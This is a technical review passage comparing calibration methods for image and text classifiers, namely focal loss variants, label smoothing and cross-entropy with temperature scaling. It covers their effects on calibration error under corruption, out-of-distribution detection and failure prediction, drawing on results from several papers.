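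Mukhoti and colleagues estimated the uncertainty of these figures by resampling the test images, which doesn't show how much retraining would change them. Lin, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Weighted Gradients for Model Calibration*, reran the nine image combinations with three random seeds and got similar results. On CIFAR-100 with ResNet-50, cross-entropy averaged 18.05 points before scaling and 3.05 after, while FLSD-53 averaged 5.53 before and 2.57 after. Scaled FLSD-53 beat scaled cross-entropy in eight of the nine combinations.

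### Telling noisy images from clean ones

For the shift test, Mukhoti and colleagues trained two networks on CIFAR-10 and evaluated them on two kinds of unfamiliar image: house numbers from SVHN, and CIFAR-10 test images with Gaussian noise at severity 5, the highest in the benchmark. They scored each image by the entropy of the prediction and reported the AUROC for separating unfamiliar images from clean CIFAR-10 images.

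Tao, Dong and Xu (2023), who proposed dual focal loss, ran the same test on two other networks. Their loss replaces the weight (1 − p)^γ with (1 − p + r)^γ, where p is the probability of the correct class and r is the largest probability below it, so an example keeps a large weight as long as r is close to p. In their results, the column headed "Weight Decay" is ordinary cross-entropy, named after the setting they tuned for it, and the column headed "Focal Loss" is FLSD-53.

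The next table combines results from both papers, all measured before temperature scaling. The ResNet-110 and Wide-ResNet rows come from Mukhoti and colleagues, and the other rows come from Tao and colleagues, who reused some of the earlier paper's trained networks.

| AUROC (%) | Cross-entropy | Label smoothing | Brier loss | FLSD-53 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise, ResNet-110 | 77.53 | 72.17 | 84.09 | 85.05 |
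| Noise, Wide-ResNet | 81.06 | 71.10 | 85.03 | 87.05 |
| Noise, ResNet-50 | 86.23 | 72.01 | 90.21 | 89.45 |
| Noise, DenseNet-121 | 87.61 | 73.67 | 87.38 | 89.47 |
| SVHN, ResNet-110 | 61.71 | 68.68 | 94.80 | 90.83 |
| SVHN, Wide-ResNet | 96.82 | 84.63 | 94.51 | 98.29 |
| SVHN, ResNet-50 | 94.32 | 78.88 | 93.59 | 92.48 |
| SVHN, DenseNet-121 | 84.43 | 78.79 | 94.65 | 89.59 |

On noise, FLSD-53 beat cross-entropy with all four networks, by between 1.9 and 7.5 points. Temperature scaling couldn't produce this gain, and with ResNet-110 it lowered the cross-entropy score from 77.5 to 75.2. The results on SVHN (house numbers) are less consistent, because cross-entropy did better than FLSD-53 with ResNet-50. Cross-entropy scores on SVHN also range from 62% to 97% depending on the network, a wider spread than most of the differences between losses. Neither paper reports how much these scores vary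 between training runs.

The benefit is not unique to focal loss. Brier loss came within about two points of FLSD-53 on noise in three cases and beat it in the fourth. (Brier loss and MMCE seem to be swapped in another table in Tao and colleagues, so their Brier figures need some care.) On noise, dual focal loss scored below plain focal loss with ResNet-50 (87.93%) and about the same as it with DenseNet-121 (89.56%).

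None of these scores measures calibration, because the test rewards high entropy on noisy images whether or not the network still recognises them. A network so robust that noise made no difference to its predictions would score only 50%. Neither paper gives its networks' accuracy on the noisy images, so we can't tell whether the lower confidence was justified.

The test also covers only Gaussian noise at severity 5, one of the 75 combinations of corruption and severity in CIFAR-10-C, the corrupted version of CIFAR-10. This is a strong corruption, and fine-grained noise may affect a network quite differently from blur or fog.

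### Calibration error on corrupted images

A direct test has to compare confidence with accuracy on the corrupted images themselves. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Target-Agnostic Calibration under Distribution Shift with Frequency-Aware Gradient Rectification*, did this for all 75 conditions of CIFAR-10-C, and for the matching versions of CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet. They averaged three training runs and fitted temperatures on clean validation data. Their comparison includes several competitors of focal loss:

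- BSCE-GRA, the method of Lin and colleagues, multiplies the cross-entropy gradient of each example by a measure of how far the whole prediction is from the label. Focal loss gives its largest gradient weights to moderately difficult examples, and this version is meant to give them to the worst predictions.
- AugMix, a form of data augmentation, trains on mixtures of randomly distorted copies of each image.
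- Frequency-aware gradient rectification (FGR) is the paper's own method, which trains partly on blurred images.

All numbers below are for DenseNet-121. The number before each arrow is the raw ECE on corrupted images, and the number after it is the ECE with a temperature fitted on clean data.

| Training method | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100-C | Tiny-ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 23.51 → 17.16 | 41.21 → 13.31 | 25.83 → 36.23 |
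| Label smoothing, α = 0.05 | 16.42 → 18.36 | 19.47 → 16.20 | 16.11 → 16.11 |
| FLSD-53 | 13.58 → 14.99 | 13.74 → 10.04 | 15.35 → 47.58 |
| Dual focal loss | 16.19 → 15.12 | 9.99 → 8.82 | 13.12 → 16.62 |
| BSCE-GRA | 11.45 → 14.11 | 11.69 → 10.86 | 13.08 → 19.96 |
| AugMix | 11.03 → 8.51 | 16.14 → 7.84 | 22.55 → 11.98 |
| FGR | 9.02 → 9.90 | 8.53 → 7.57 | 12.39 → 11.16 |

The raw figures clearly favour focal loss. FLSD-53 had a lower ECE than cross-entropy, by 10 points on CIFAR-10-C, 27 on CIFAR-100-C and 10 on Tiny-ImageNet-C. Better accuracy doesn't explain this, since FLSD-53 was slightly less accurate than cross-entropy on CIFAR-10-C and Tiny-ImageNet-C. But FLSD-53 was still poorly calibrated on CIFAR-10-C, with an ECE of 13.58. Mukhoti and colleagues had measured an ECE of 1.22 on clean CIFAR-10 images with the same architecture and loss.

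A fairer comparison also gives cross-entropy a fitted temperature. Unscaled FLSD-53 then leads by 3.6 points on CIFAR-10-C but trails by 0.4 on CIFAR-100-C. When both have a fitted temperature, FLSD-53 leads by 2.2 points on CIFAR-10-C and 3.3 on CIFAR-100-C. These last two differences are the best estimate here of what focal loss adds beyond lowering confidence overall. They support the view that focal loss helps on corrupted images, but they are small compared with the raw gains of 10 and 27 points.

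#### A cushion of underconfidence

On CIFAR-10-C, the temperature made calibration worse for FLSD-53, label smoothing and BSCE-GRA, probably because these losses leave a network slightly underconfident on clean images. The best temperature for clean data is then below 1, which also raises confidence on corrupted images, where the network is already overconfident. If so, part of the apparent robustness came from the initial underconfidence, which corruption has to offset before it makes the network overconfident.

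The most extreme case is Tiny-ImageNet-C, where temperature scaling raised the ECE of FLSD-53 from 15.35 to 47.58 points. The model was right on only 22% of the images, so it can't have been underconfident by 48 points. The error must be mostly overconfidence, and the temperature must have sharpened the predictions. In earlier experiments by Mukhoti and colleagues, a different network trained with FLSD-53 on Tiny-ImageNet needed no scaling. Someone who recalibrates a focal-loss model on clean data should at least check whether the temperature is above or below 1.

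FGR shows more directly how a cushion differs from a real gain. Zhang and colleagues start from the idea that networks rely on fine texture, which corruption tends to destroy. From epoch 200 of 350, they remove fine detail from a share of the training images, using the same kind of compression as JPEG, and train on the mixture with dual focal loss. This tends to make the network underconfident on clean images. They therefore compute a second gradient, c, from a differentiable version of ECE on the unfiltered images. If the main gradient m points against it (m·c < 0), they remove the conflicting part:

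m′ = m − (m·c / ‖c‖²)·c

To a first approximation, a small step along −m′ does not increase calibration error on the clean training images. The whole procedure adds 18% to training time.

They also tested the two parts separately. They evidently used another network for this, since the full method's ECE on CIFAR-10-C is 6.78 points there rather than 9.02.

| ECE (points) | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-100-C |
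|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered images only | 11.54 | 9.78 | 11.65 | 9.70 |
| Gradient correction only | 2.24 | 18.60 | 2.96 | 27.52 |
| Both (FGR) | 0.65 | 6.78 | 2.84 | 10.50 |

Filtering alone gives nearly the same ECE on clean and corrupted images, as one would expect if the network is too cautious on clean images and too confident on corrupted ones. Careful calibration on clean images alone leaves a large error under corruption. Only the combination gives a low ECE on both, at least for CIFAR-10, and the part that helps with corruption is a change to the training images. AugMix also changes the training images. It raised accuracy on CIFAR-10-C from 74% to 82% and, with temperature scaling, had a lower ECE there than any of the losses. However, it isn't a safe default, because its accuracy on Tiny-ImageNet-C was only 15%, against 24% for cross-entropy.

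#### Pretrained transformers

The best results for a focal-type loss come from transformers pretrained on ImageNet. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned three of them with cross-entropy and with dual focal loss. For ViT-Small, dual focal loss lowered ECE from 5.47 to 2.62 points on CIFAR-10-C and from 9.76 to 4.26 on CIFAR-100-C, while accuracy stayed within about half a point. For the other two transformers, ECE fell by roughly 3 to 5 points on each set. Adding FGR brought little further improvement, and ViT-Small did slightly worse with it than with dual focal loss alone.

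Dual focal loss could have produced its whole improvement on corrupted images just by changing the scale of the logits. ViT-Small had almost the same ECE with both losses on clean CIFAR-10 images (0.75 and 0.69), but at 98.5% accuracy a large change in scale can leave ECE almost unchanged. Suppose the first model was overconfident by its full 0.75 points and the second underconfident by its full 0.69. Their mean confidences would be 99.3% and 97.8%. In a two-class task where all answers share the same confidence, a temperature of 1.3 turns the first figure into the second. On corrupted images, the same temperature would lower confidence from 95.7% to about 91.5%, close to the accuracy of 90%. The paper gives no temperature-scaled results for these models that would test this explanation.

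The network mattered more than the loss. With plain cross-entropy, the pretrained ViT-Small had a lower ECE on CIFAR-10-C than the DenseNet trained from scratch did with any method in the larger table.

### When focal loss overcorrects

Focal loss can worsen calibration even on clean data if the network is not very overconfident to begin with. On the film reviews, Mukhoti and colleagues found that a fixed γ of 3 raised ECE from 7.37 to 16.05 points. The model was right on 88% of the reviews, so its mean confidence must have been around 72% if all the error was underconfidence. The best temperature was 0.5, which doubles the logits, and it brought ECE down to 1.78, the lowest figure for that task. Rescaling could therefore correct the model's confidence, but the raw values were not reliable as probabilities.

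Calibration depended heavily on γ here. The raw ECE was 6.78 points at γ = 1 and 3.05 at γ = 2, which needed no temperature scaling, but it rose to 16.05 at γ = 3. On CIFAR-100, γ = 3 had given the lowest raw ECE of the three values with every network, so a value tuned on one task can work poorly on another.

*AdaFocal* reports the same failure on a much larger scale. On ImageNet with ResNet-50, cross-entropy had an ECE of 2.93 points and FLSD-53 had 16.77, using bins with equal numbers of images instead of equal widths. Two other networks gave similar results. The cross-entropy ResNet-50 was already slightly underconfident, with a best temperature of 0.88, so there was no overconfidence for focal loss to offset. Temperature scaling removed most of FLSD-53's calibration error, but its ECE was still 2.62 points afterwards, against 1.50 for cross-entropy.

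The remedy in *AdaFocal* is to let γ follow the network's behaviour. After each epoch it sorts the validation images by confidence into 15 bins with equal numbers of images, and computes the mean confidence C_b and accuracy A_b in each. Each bin has its own γ, which starts at 1 and changes by the rule

γ_b ← γ_b · exp(C_b − A_b)

Each training example uses the γ of the bin that contains p, the probability of its correct class. If a bin stays overconfident by 5 points, its γ grows by about 5% per epoch and doubles in 14 epochs. If the bin is underconfident, its γ shrinks. When γ falls below 0.2, the method switches to the inverse focal loss, −(1 + p)^|γ| · log p, which raises confidence by giving examples the network already gets right more weight than cross-entropy does. To keep training stable, the method limits γ to between −2 and 20, where negative values stand for the inverse loss.

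The final γ values in *AdaFocal* differ greatly between datasets. On CIFAR-10, γ ended near 1 in the high-confidence bins and near 20 in the low-confidence ones. On ImageNet, every bin except the top one switched to the inverse loss at some point. *AdaFocal* achieved an ECE of 1.87 points for ResNet-50 on ImageNet, and it had the lowest raw ECE in 14 of 15 combinations of dataset and network.

Dual focal loss addresses the same problem more simply, since it needs no validation data during training, but its results have been less stable. Tao and colleagues chose γ by cross-validation and reported an ECE of 0.81 points for a Wide-ResNet on CIFAR-10 and 1.50 for ResNet-50 on Tiny-ImageNet. Lin and colleagues, a team that includes Tao and both coauthors, fixed γ at 5 and got 3.32 and 6.71.

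*AdaFocal* repeats the AUROC test with SVHN and severe Gaussian noise as the shifted inputs, and reports better separation than with FLSD-53. This test again measures how well the network detects unfamiliar images, not its calibration. The method could improve or worsen calibration under corruption, because it adjusts γ using clean validation images. It removes underconfidence on those images, which may hurt calibration on corrupted ones, since that underconfidence seems to have helped FLSD-53 on CIFAR-10-C.

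## The case for ordinary training followed by recalibration

Focal loss kept only a small part of its calibration lead over cross-entropy on clean images once both had a fitted temperature. Wang, Feng and Zhang (2021) generalize from results like this in *Rethinking Calibration of Deep Neural Networks*. They argue that overconfidence after training does little harm if users are going to recalibrate anyway, so the best loss is the one that gives the best calibration after recalibration. In their view this is usually cross-entropy, because a loss that flattens confidence can also erase the differences between examples that recalibration relies on.

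An invented two-class example shows how this could happen. Half the inputs are easy and half are hard, and two networks each get 95% of the easy ones and 65% of the hard ones right. The first network is overconfident, with 99% confidence on easy inputs and 72% on hard ones, for an ECE of 5.5 points. Dividing its logits by 1.56 corrects these confidences to 95% and 65%. The second gives 80% confidence to every answer. Its ECE is already zero, but no adjustment of its confidence can separate the easy answers from the hard ones. The Brier score reflects this difference, at 0.275 for the first network after scaling and 0.32 for the second.

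### What label smoothing erases

Later papers usually cite Müller, Kornblith and Hinton (2019), in *When Does Label Smoothing Help?*, for the claim that label smoothing improves calibration. They compared it with temperature scaling on three tasks, with these ECEs in percentage points:

| Task and network | Cross-entropy | Cross-entropy, scaled | Label smoothing, unscaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-56 | 15.0 | 2.1 (T = 1.9) | 2.4 (α = 0.05) |
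| ImageNet, Inception-v4 | 7.1 | 2.2 (T = 1.4) | 3.5 (α = 0.1) |
| English–German translation, Transformer | 5.6 | 1.8 (T = 1.13) | 1.9 (α = 0.1) |

Label smoothing removed most of the calibration error on CIFAR-100 and in translation, and about half of it on ImageNet. But temperature scaling did slightly better on all three, so even these results show label smoothing to be a substitute for recalibration, not an improvement on it. In translation, changing the temperature of the smoothed model only made its calibration worse. The translation model trained with ordinary labels also had a lower average cross-entropy at every temperature tested, although the smoothed model had a higher BLEU score.

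In the same paper, Müller and colleagues found that label smoothing has a side effect on the features that feed the last layer. That layer has one weight vector per class, which works as a template. The closer an image's features are to a template, the higher the logit for that class. Smoothed labels give every wrong class the same small share, so training pushes each image's features towards their own template and to an equal distance from all the others. Müller and colleagues showed this by projecting the features of three classes onto the plane through their three templates. Ordinary labels gave broad clusters, while smoothing with α = 0.1 gave tight ones at the corners of an equilateral triangle. On ImageNet, they compared two breeds of poodle with the tench, a fish. With ordinary labels, the features changed gradually between the poodles and the fish, so they could have been used to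 measure how much a given poodle looked like a tench. Label smoothing erased almost all of this information.

The loss appears in distillation, where a small "student" network learns to imitate the probabilities of a larger "teacher". The student benefits from how the teacher divides probability among the wrong classes. On handwritten digits, a teacher regularised with dropout had 0.67% test error and its student had 0.74%. A teacher trained with label smoothing had a lower error, 0.59%, but its student had a higher one, 0.91%.

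Müller and colleagues did not think the erased information mattered for calibration. The clusters were tight on training images, but on CIFAR-100 validation images they spread out towards the centre and covered the full range of confidence. Wang and colleagues argued two years later that recalibration needs some of the lost information.

### Cross-entropy after recalibration

Wang and colleagues trained a ResNet-32 on SVHN, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and a small convolutional network on 20 Newsgroups, five times each. They compared cross-entropy against label smoothing, focal loss and an L1 penalty, which adds a multiple of the summed absolute logits to the loss. They did not test the entropy penalty. For each dataset, they chose the penalty strengths that gave the lowest raw ECE on the test data.

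They then recalibrated every network separately with temperature scaling and with histogram binning, which sorts held-out answers into 15 bins by confidence and replaces every confidence in a bin with that bin's accuracy. The table gives mean ECE in points as raw → temperature scaling / histogram binning.

| Dataset | Cross-entropy | Label smoothing | L1 penalty | Focal loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
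| SVHN | 3.03 → 0.72 / 0.68 | 1.84 → 1.35 / 0.70 | 1.85 → 1.22 / 0.73 | 1.01 → 0.80 / 0.96 |
| CIFAR-10 | 6.43 → 0.95 / 0.74 | 2.72 → 2.54 / 0.94 | 2.93 → 2.71 / 1.16 | 3.00 → 1.39 / 1.65 |
| CIFAR-100 | 19.53 → 1.35 / 1.27 | 2.27 → 1.37 / 2.01 | 8.07 → 3.92 / 1.56 | 2.34 → 2.14 / 1.83 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 20.82 → 3.11 / 2.52 | 5.85 → 5.22 / 2.67 | 13.31 → 2.71 / 2.61 | 3.82 → 3.77 / 3.16 |

Cross-entropy had the highest raw ECE on every dataset and the lowest recalibrated ECE in seven of the eight comparisons. The exception was 20 Newsgroups with temperature scaling, where the L1 penalty did better. But label smoothing trailed by only 0.02 points on CIFAR-100 with temperature scaling and on SVHN with histogram binning, far less than the variation between runs.

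On CIFAR-10, the penalised networks were still overconfident in their less certain answers after temperature scaling, most clearly with label smoothing and the L1 penalty. Wang and colleagues concluded that the penalties make average confidence match average accuracy but do little to correct the confidence on individual examples.

#### Easy and hard examples

One explanation is that the penalties destroy information about how hard each example is. Networks usually learn easy examples first. Later in training, the network fits the hard ones while the penalty limits its confidence on the easy ones, so it ends up similarly confident on both.

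To test this, they recorded when the network learned each training image, meaning the epoch after which it never misclassified that image again. With cross-entropy, the largest logits covered a wide range and partly separated images learned early from those learned late. Label smoothing and the L1 penalty bunched these logits together, and focal loss compressed them less. They also fitted a temperature on the test data after every epoch to find roughly the best ECE that temperature scaling could reach. With label smoothing, this best ECE started to rise partway through training, and it rose earlier and further for larger α.

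This evidence suggests a loss of information but doesn't isolate it from other causes. The logits came from training images, and Müller and colleagues had seen the tight clusters loosen on validation images. ECE is also the wrong measure of lost information, since the flat network in the invented example has lost all information about hardness and still has an ECE of zero. On CIFAR-10, label smoothing trailed cross-entropy by 1.59 points after temperature scaling but by only 0.20 after histogram binning. Much of its deficit there seems to have another cause, distorted confidence that a single temperature can't correct but a more flexible method can.

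#### Inverse focal loss

Wang and colleagues reasoned that if flattening confidence does harm, sharpening it might help, and proposed inverse focal loss, −(1 + p)^γ · log p, which *AdaFocal* later used for underconfident bins. Its gradient is the cross-entropy gradient times (1 + p)^γ + γ·p·(1 + p)^(γ−1)·log p. For γ = 1 this factor is 0.87 at p = 0.1, 1.15 at p = 0.5 and 1.81 at p = 0.9, so examples that the network already gets right have larger gradients than under cross-entropy, though still smaller than those of hard examples.

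As expected, inverse focal loss had worse raw calibration than cross-entropy in most cases. After temperature scaling, it had a lower ECE than cross-entropy on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Cross-entropy was already good on SVHN, and ordinary focal loss with γ = 1 was best on 20 Newsgroups. With histogram binning, inverse focal loss did better than cross-entropy on CIFAR-100 but worse on SVHN and CIFAR-10. These mixed results don't make a strong case for the new loss, but they show that a network can become more overconfident and still end up better calibrated after scaling.

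### Measuring what recalibration cannot repair

Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Early Stopping*, put the argument on firmer ground. For a proper loss such as cross-entropy or the Brier score, the expected loss of a classifier f is the sum of its calibration error and its refinement error. They proved that the refinement error is the loss that remains after the best possible recalibration:

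refinement error = min_g Risk(g ∘ f)

calibration error = Risk(f) − min_g Risk(g ∘ f)

Here Risk is the expected loss, and g ranges over all functions that turn one set of predicted probabilities into another. Recalibration can remove the calibration error after training, but it can't separate inputs to which f assigns the same probabilities. Temperature scaling leaves the refinement error unchanged, because anyone who knows T can undo it.

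Berta and colleagues conclude that training should aim only at low refinement error, so they keep the epoch with the lowest validation loss after temperature scaling. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, this usually gave a lower final test loss than selecting the epoch by raw validation loss. They did not compare label smoothing or focal loss, but their result shows how to test these methods, by recalibrating each network and then comparing the networks on a proper loss instead of ECE.

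Horowitz and Gal (2026) make such a comparison in *Neighborhood Smoothing for Calibration*, using 11 settings that cover images, text and tabular data. They used validation cross-entropy both to tune every method and to fit the temperatures. The table shows results for five of the settings after temperature scaling. "Loss" is the average cross-entropy on test data.

| Dataset | ECE: cross-entropy | ECE: label smoothing | ECE: focal loss | Loss: cross-entropy | Loss: label smoothing | Loss: focal loss |
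|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 0.64 | 1.41 | 0.91 | 0.186 | 0.219 | 0.181 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-50 | 1.61 | 2.52 | 2.08 | 0.849 | 0.895 | 0.845 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 1.98 | 2.46 | 2.26 | 1.442 | 1.456 | 1.495 |
| Covertype (tabular) | 1.27 | 1.19 | 2.90 | 0.248 | 0.259 | 0.293 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 2.08 | 2.67 | 4.53 | 0.731 | 0.636 | 0.707 |

Label smoothing had a higher test loss than cross-entropy in all five image settings. On CIFAR-10 its loss was higher even though its networks were slightly more accurate, so its probabilities must have been worse in some way that temperature scaling could not fix. It did much better than cross-entropy on 20 Newsgroups, but its accuracy was also six points higher.

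Someone who prefers cross-entropy to these losses can still change how the model is trained. Horowitz and Gal's own method keeps cross-entropy and adds a penalty when training examples with similar features get different predictions. After temperature scaling, it had the lowest test loss of the eight methods in seven of the eight image and tabular settings.

### Tight clusters and confident errors

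Neural collapse may explain why label smoothing does badly after scaling. It occurs when training continues long after the training error has reached zero. The network's last-layer features for each class shrink towards a single point, and these points move to equal distances from one another. In *Cross Entropy versus Label Smoothing*, Guo, Ross and colleagues (2024) trained networks for 800 epochs and found that label smoothing makes both changes faster and more complete. Müller and colleagues had seen the same tight, evenly spaced clusters.

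With α = 0.05, they measured these ECEs before and after temperature scaling, using 20 bins:

| Dataset | Cross-entropy | Label smoothing |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 5.13 → 1.41 | 3.78 → 1.89 |
| CIFAR-100 | 9.89 → 5.56 | 6.73 → 6.52 |
| STL-10 | 10.51 → 1.30 | 12.51 → 2.12 |

Cross-entropy was better on all three datasets after scaling. Guo, Ross and colleagues attribute this to the shrinking clusters. When the network misclassifies a test image, tighter clustering puts the image's features closer to the centre of the wrong class, which makes the error more confident. Label smoothing also keeps the weights and features small, which lowers confidence overall and hides the problem until someone rescales the logits. In their CIFAR-10 training curves, misclassified test images did move closer to the wrong centres as ECE rose. But this is only a correlation, because the experiments did not vary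 the clustering separately from the loss.

Weight decay seems to follow the same pattern. Wang and Zhang (2024), in *Calibration Bottleneck*, found that stronger weight decay makes networks harder to recalibrate and leaves them worse calibrated in the end. They too blame over-compressed features. Stronger weight decay had looked like a remedy because Guo, Pleiss and colleagues linked weak regularisation to overconfidence in 2017.

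### Does the charge fit focal loss?

The evidence against label smoothing is fairly consistent. After both were scaled, label smoothing had a higher ECE than cross-entropy in all 11 of Mukhoti and colleagues' comparisons and in at least eight of Horowitz and Gal's 11 settings. The studies disagree about focal loss. The focal loss variant FLSD-53 still did better than scaled cross-entropy in all 11 of Mukhoti and colleagues' comparisons, but focal loss did worse on all four of Wang and colleagues' datasets and in at least nine of Horowitz and Gal's settings.

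Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of γ. Wang and colleagues chose it for the lowest raw ECE and then judged the result after recalibration, which is a different goal. On 20 Newsgroups they therefore used γ = 5 for every example, and accuracy fell from 72.9% to 59.2%. At that setting, an example with p = 0.5 has only 14% of the gradient it would have under cross-entropy. FLSD-53 uses γ = 5 only when p is below 0.2, and its accuracy on the same dataset fell by 1.3 points. With a fixed γ of 3, focal loss leads after scaling in eight of Mukhoti and colleagues' comparisons, down from 11, and 20 Newsgroups is one of the three where it no longer leads.

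The choice of temperature probably matters less. Mukhoti and colleagues searched in steps of 0.1 for the temperature with the lowest validation ECE, because this gave stronger baselines than fitting on validation cross-entropy. If anything, the coarse steps should have hurt focal loss more, since 0.1 is a tenth of its temperature near 1 but only a twenty-fifth of a temperature near 2.5.

The cross-entropy networks themselves differ more. For ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100 after temperature scaling, focal loss had almost the same ECE in Mukhoti and colleagues' study (2.00) as in Horowitz and Gal's (2.08), but cross-entropy had 3.42 in the first and 1.61 in the second. The pattern is the same on CIFAR-10. Horowitz and Gal trained for 200 epochs instead of 350 and kept the epoch with the lowest validation loss, so their networks had less time to become overconfident. Focal loss may therefore protect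 against overtraining that a well-chosen stopping point also prevents. Overtraining can't fully explain the difference, though, because Wang and colleagues' smaller ResNet-32 had a raw ECE of 19.53 points on CIFAR-100, and temperature scaling still reduced it to 1.35.

It is also unclear whether plain temperature scaling is the right calibrator for this comparison. Komisarenko and Kull combined it with the sharpening map implicit in focal loss, which worked better than temperature scaling alone on three image datasets. With histogram binning, focal loss still trailed cross-entropy on all four of Wang and colleagues' datasets.

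The evidence that focal loss destroys information is weaker than the evidence that label smoothing does. In Horowitz and Gal's results, focal loss had a lower test loss than cross-entropy after scaling in all four CIFAR settings, although only one of the differences was clearly larger than the variation between runs. It did worse on Tiny-ImageNet and all three tabular datasets. Mukhoti and colleagues' 110-layer network also identified far more images that it could safely classify with over 99% confidence when trained with FLSD-53, which is hard to reconcile with a loss of information about which images are easy.

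Cross-entropy can also lose information. In *On the Limitations of Temperature Scaling for Distributions with Overlaps*, Chidambaram and Ge (2024) identify a bottleneck for temperature scaling and note that modified training often outperforms it. When classes overlap, some inputs are ambiguous. A network that has memorised their labels may be nearly certain about both ambiguous and clear inputs, and rescaling its outputs with a single temperature cannot then separate the two.

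### The data that recalibration needs

In all of these comparisons, the calibrator was fitted on data from the same source as the test data. In Berta and colleagues' theorem, the best calibrator replaces each prediction with the true class frequencies among inputs that receive that prediction. Those frequencies depend on the set of inputs, so a calibrator fitted on clear images can be wrong for foggy ones, however much information the network's outputs retain. Wang and colleagues left distribution shift to future work and wrote that it might matter most in practice.

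When the new conditions are known and someone can label examples from them, fitting a new temperature takes little data. Wang and colleagues got low ECEs with as few as 1,000 held-out images. Without such labels, a network trained with cross-entropy has to use a temperature fitted under other conditions.

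## The case that label smoothing damages the ranking of confidence

The comparisons so far judge label smoothing mainly by its calibration error, before or after recalibration. A separate objection is that smoothing can lower ECE yet worsen the ranking of a network's confidences, which harms selective classification and OOD detection. Temperature scaling does not fix this because it hardly changes the ranking.

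### Unfamiliar images

Lee and Cheon (2020), in *Soft Labeling Affects Out-of-Distribution Detection of Deep Neural Networks*, tested how label smoothing affects OOD detection. They trained a 40-layer Wide-ResNet on SVHN, CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 and measured how well it separated test images from images in five unfamiliar datasets, such as handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. AUROC was lower than without smoothing at every smoothing strength α they tried, including 0.001 and 0.1, and it fell further as α increased. On SVHN and CIFAR-10, the steepest fall came after α passed the value with the lowest ECE. Even at that value, where both calibration and accuracy had improved, OOD detection was worse than without smoothing.

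Their explanation compares smoothing with outlier exposure, a method that trains a network on extra images from outside its classes. Write C(a, b) = −Σ_k a_k log b_k for the cross-entropy between two distributions, and u for the uniform distribution. The two losses are

outlier exposure: C(q, p_familiar) + λ·C(u, p_unfamiliar)

label smoothing: (1 − α)·C(q, p_familiar) + α·C(u, p_familiar)

Outlier exposure rewards uniform predictions only on unfamiliar images. Label smoothing applies the same reward to the training images, so it partly teaches the network to treat familiar inputs as unfamiliar.

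Lower confidence on familiar images harms detection only if confidence on unfamiliar ones falls by less, a condition the comparison leaves out. Label smoothing may meet this condition because its target is finite. With ten classes and α = 0.1, training keeps confidence on familiar images near 91%, while under cross-entropy it can reach 99.99%. An unfamiliar image that looks like a cat and gets 91% confidence would therefore stand out from the familiar images under cross-entropy but not under label smoothing.

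Soft targets do not seem to damage the ranking of confidence by themselves. Lee and Cheon trained a teacher network with outlier exposure, then trained a student on familiar images alone, using the teacher's probabilities as targets. The student detected house numbers as unfamiliar about as well as the teacher (AUROC of 94.5% against 94.2%) and handwritten digits better (91.0% against 84.3%). Label smoothing differs in that it gives every wrong class the same share of the probability on every image.

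Mukhoti, Tao and their colleagues reported AUROC scores on noisy images and house numbers. Label smoothing did worse than cross-entropy in seven of the eight comparisons, while focal loss did better than cross-entropy in seven.

### A network's own errors

Most inputs to a working system come from known classes, so its mistakes on those inputs may matter more than unfamiliar inputs. *Rethinking Confidence Calibration for Failure Prediction* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) examines whether methods that improve calibration also help to detect these mistakes. *Revisiting Confidence Estimation* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is a longer paper that extends this work. The table gives the longer paper's AUROC for separating right answers from wrong ones, averaged over three training runs.

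| Dataset and network | Cross-entropy | Label smoothing | Focal loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-110 | 90.13 | 81.41 | 90.66 |
| CIFAR-10, Wide-ResNet | 93.14 | 83.59 | 92.20 |
| CIFAR-10, DenseNet | 93.14 | 82.79 | 92.74 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-110 | 84.91 | 82.40 | 84.63 |
| CIFAR-100, Wide-ResNet | 88.50 | 86.82 | 87.70 |
| CIFAR-100, DenseNet | 86.20 | 85.47 | 86.07 |

Label smoothing lowered AUROC by 9 to 10 points on CIFAR-10 and by 1 to 3 on CIFAR-100. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 hardly changed, so the drop there comes almost entirely from worse ranking. Focal loss never lowered AUROC by more than a point and raised it slightly once, but it brought no general improvement, even though it calibrated the networks much better. In the earlier paper, focal loss cut the ECE of ResNet-110 on CIFAR-10 from 4.14 to 1.60 points, while AUROC was 90.76% with cross-entropy and 90.70% with focal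 loss.

The damage matters more when the user sets a strict confidence threshold for accepting answers. At a lenient threshold that accepts 95% of correct answers, ResNet-110 on CIFAR-10 also accepts 46.0% of its errors with smoothing and 43.3% without. On CIFAR-100, smoothing does slightly better, at 64.6% against 65.7% without. If AUROC falls by 9 points while this figure barely changes, most of the misplaced errors must be among the most confident answers. A lenient threshold accepts those errors with or without smoothing, so they matter mainly at a strict threshold, which is meant to exclude them.

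Another of their measures averages the error rate over all possible thresholds. It plots the error rate among accepted answers against coverage, the share of answers accepted, and takes the area under the curve. For ResNet-110 on CIFAR-10 the average was 0.95% with cross-entropy, 0.99% with focal loss and 2.59% with label smoothing. (The paper describes the last increase as 16.37 "percentages", but its table multiplies these values by 1,000, so the rise is 1.6 percentage points.)

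Zhu and colleagues attribute the damage to underconfidence on right answers. Their evidence is that smoothing lowers ECE overall but raises it on right answers alone. The increase is hard to interpret because accuracy among right answers is 100% by definition, so even a perfectly calibrated network would have a calibration error there. Their confidence plots are better evidence, because they show more overlap between the confidence of right and wrong answers under smoothing.

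They also tried temperature scaling on the cross-entropy networks. A temperature fitted on validation data lowered AUROC by 0.2 to 1.8 points in all six combinations of dataset and network. Even a temperature chosen on the test data raised it by less than 0.3 points.

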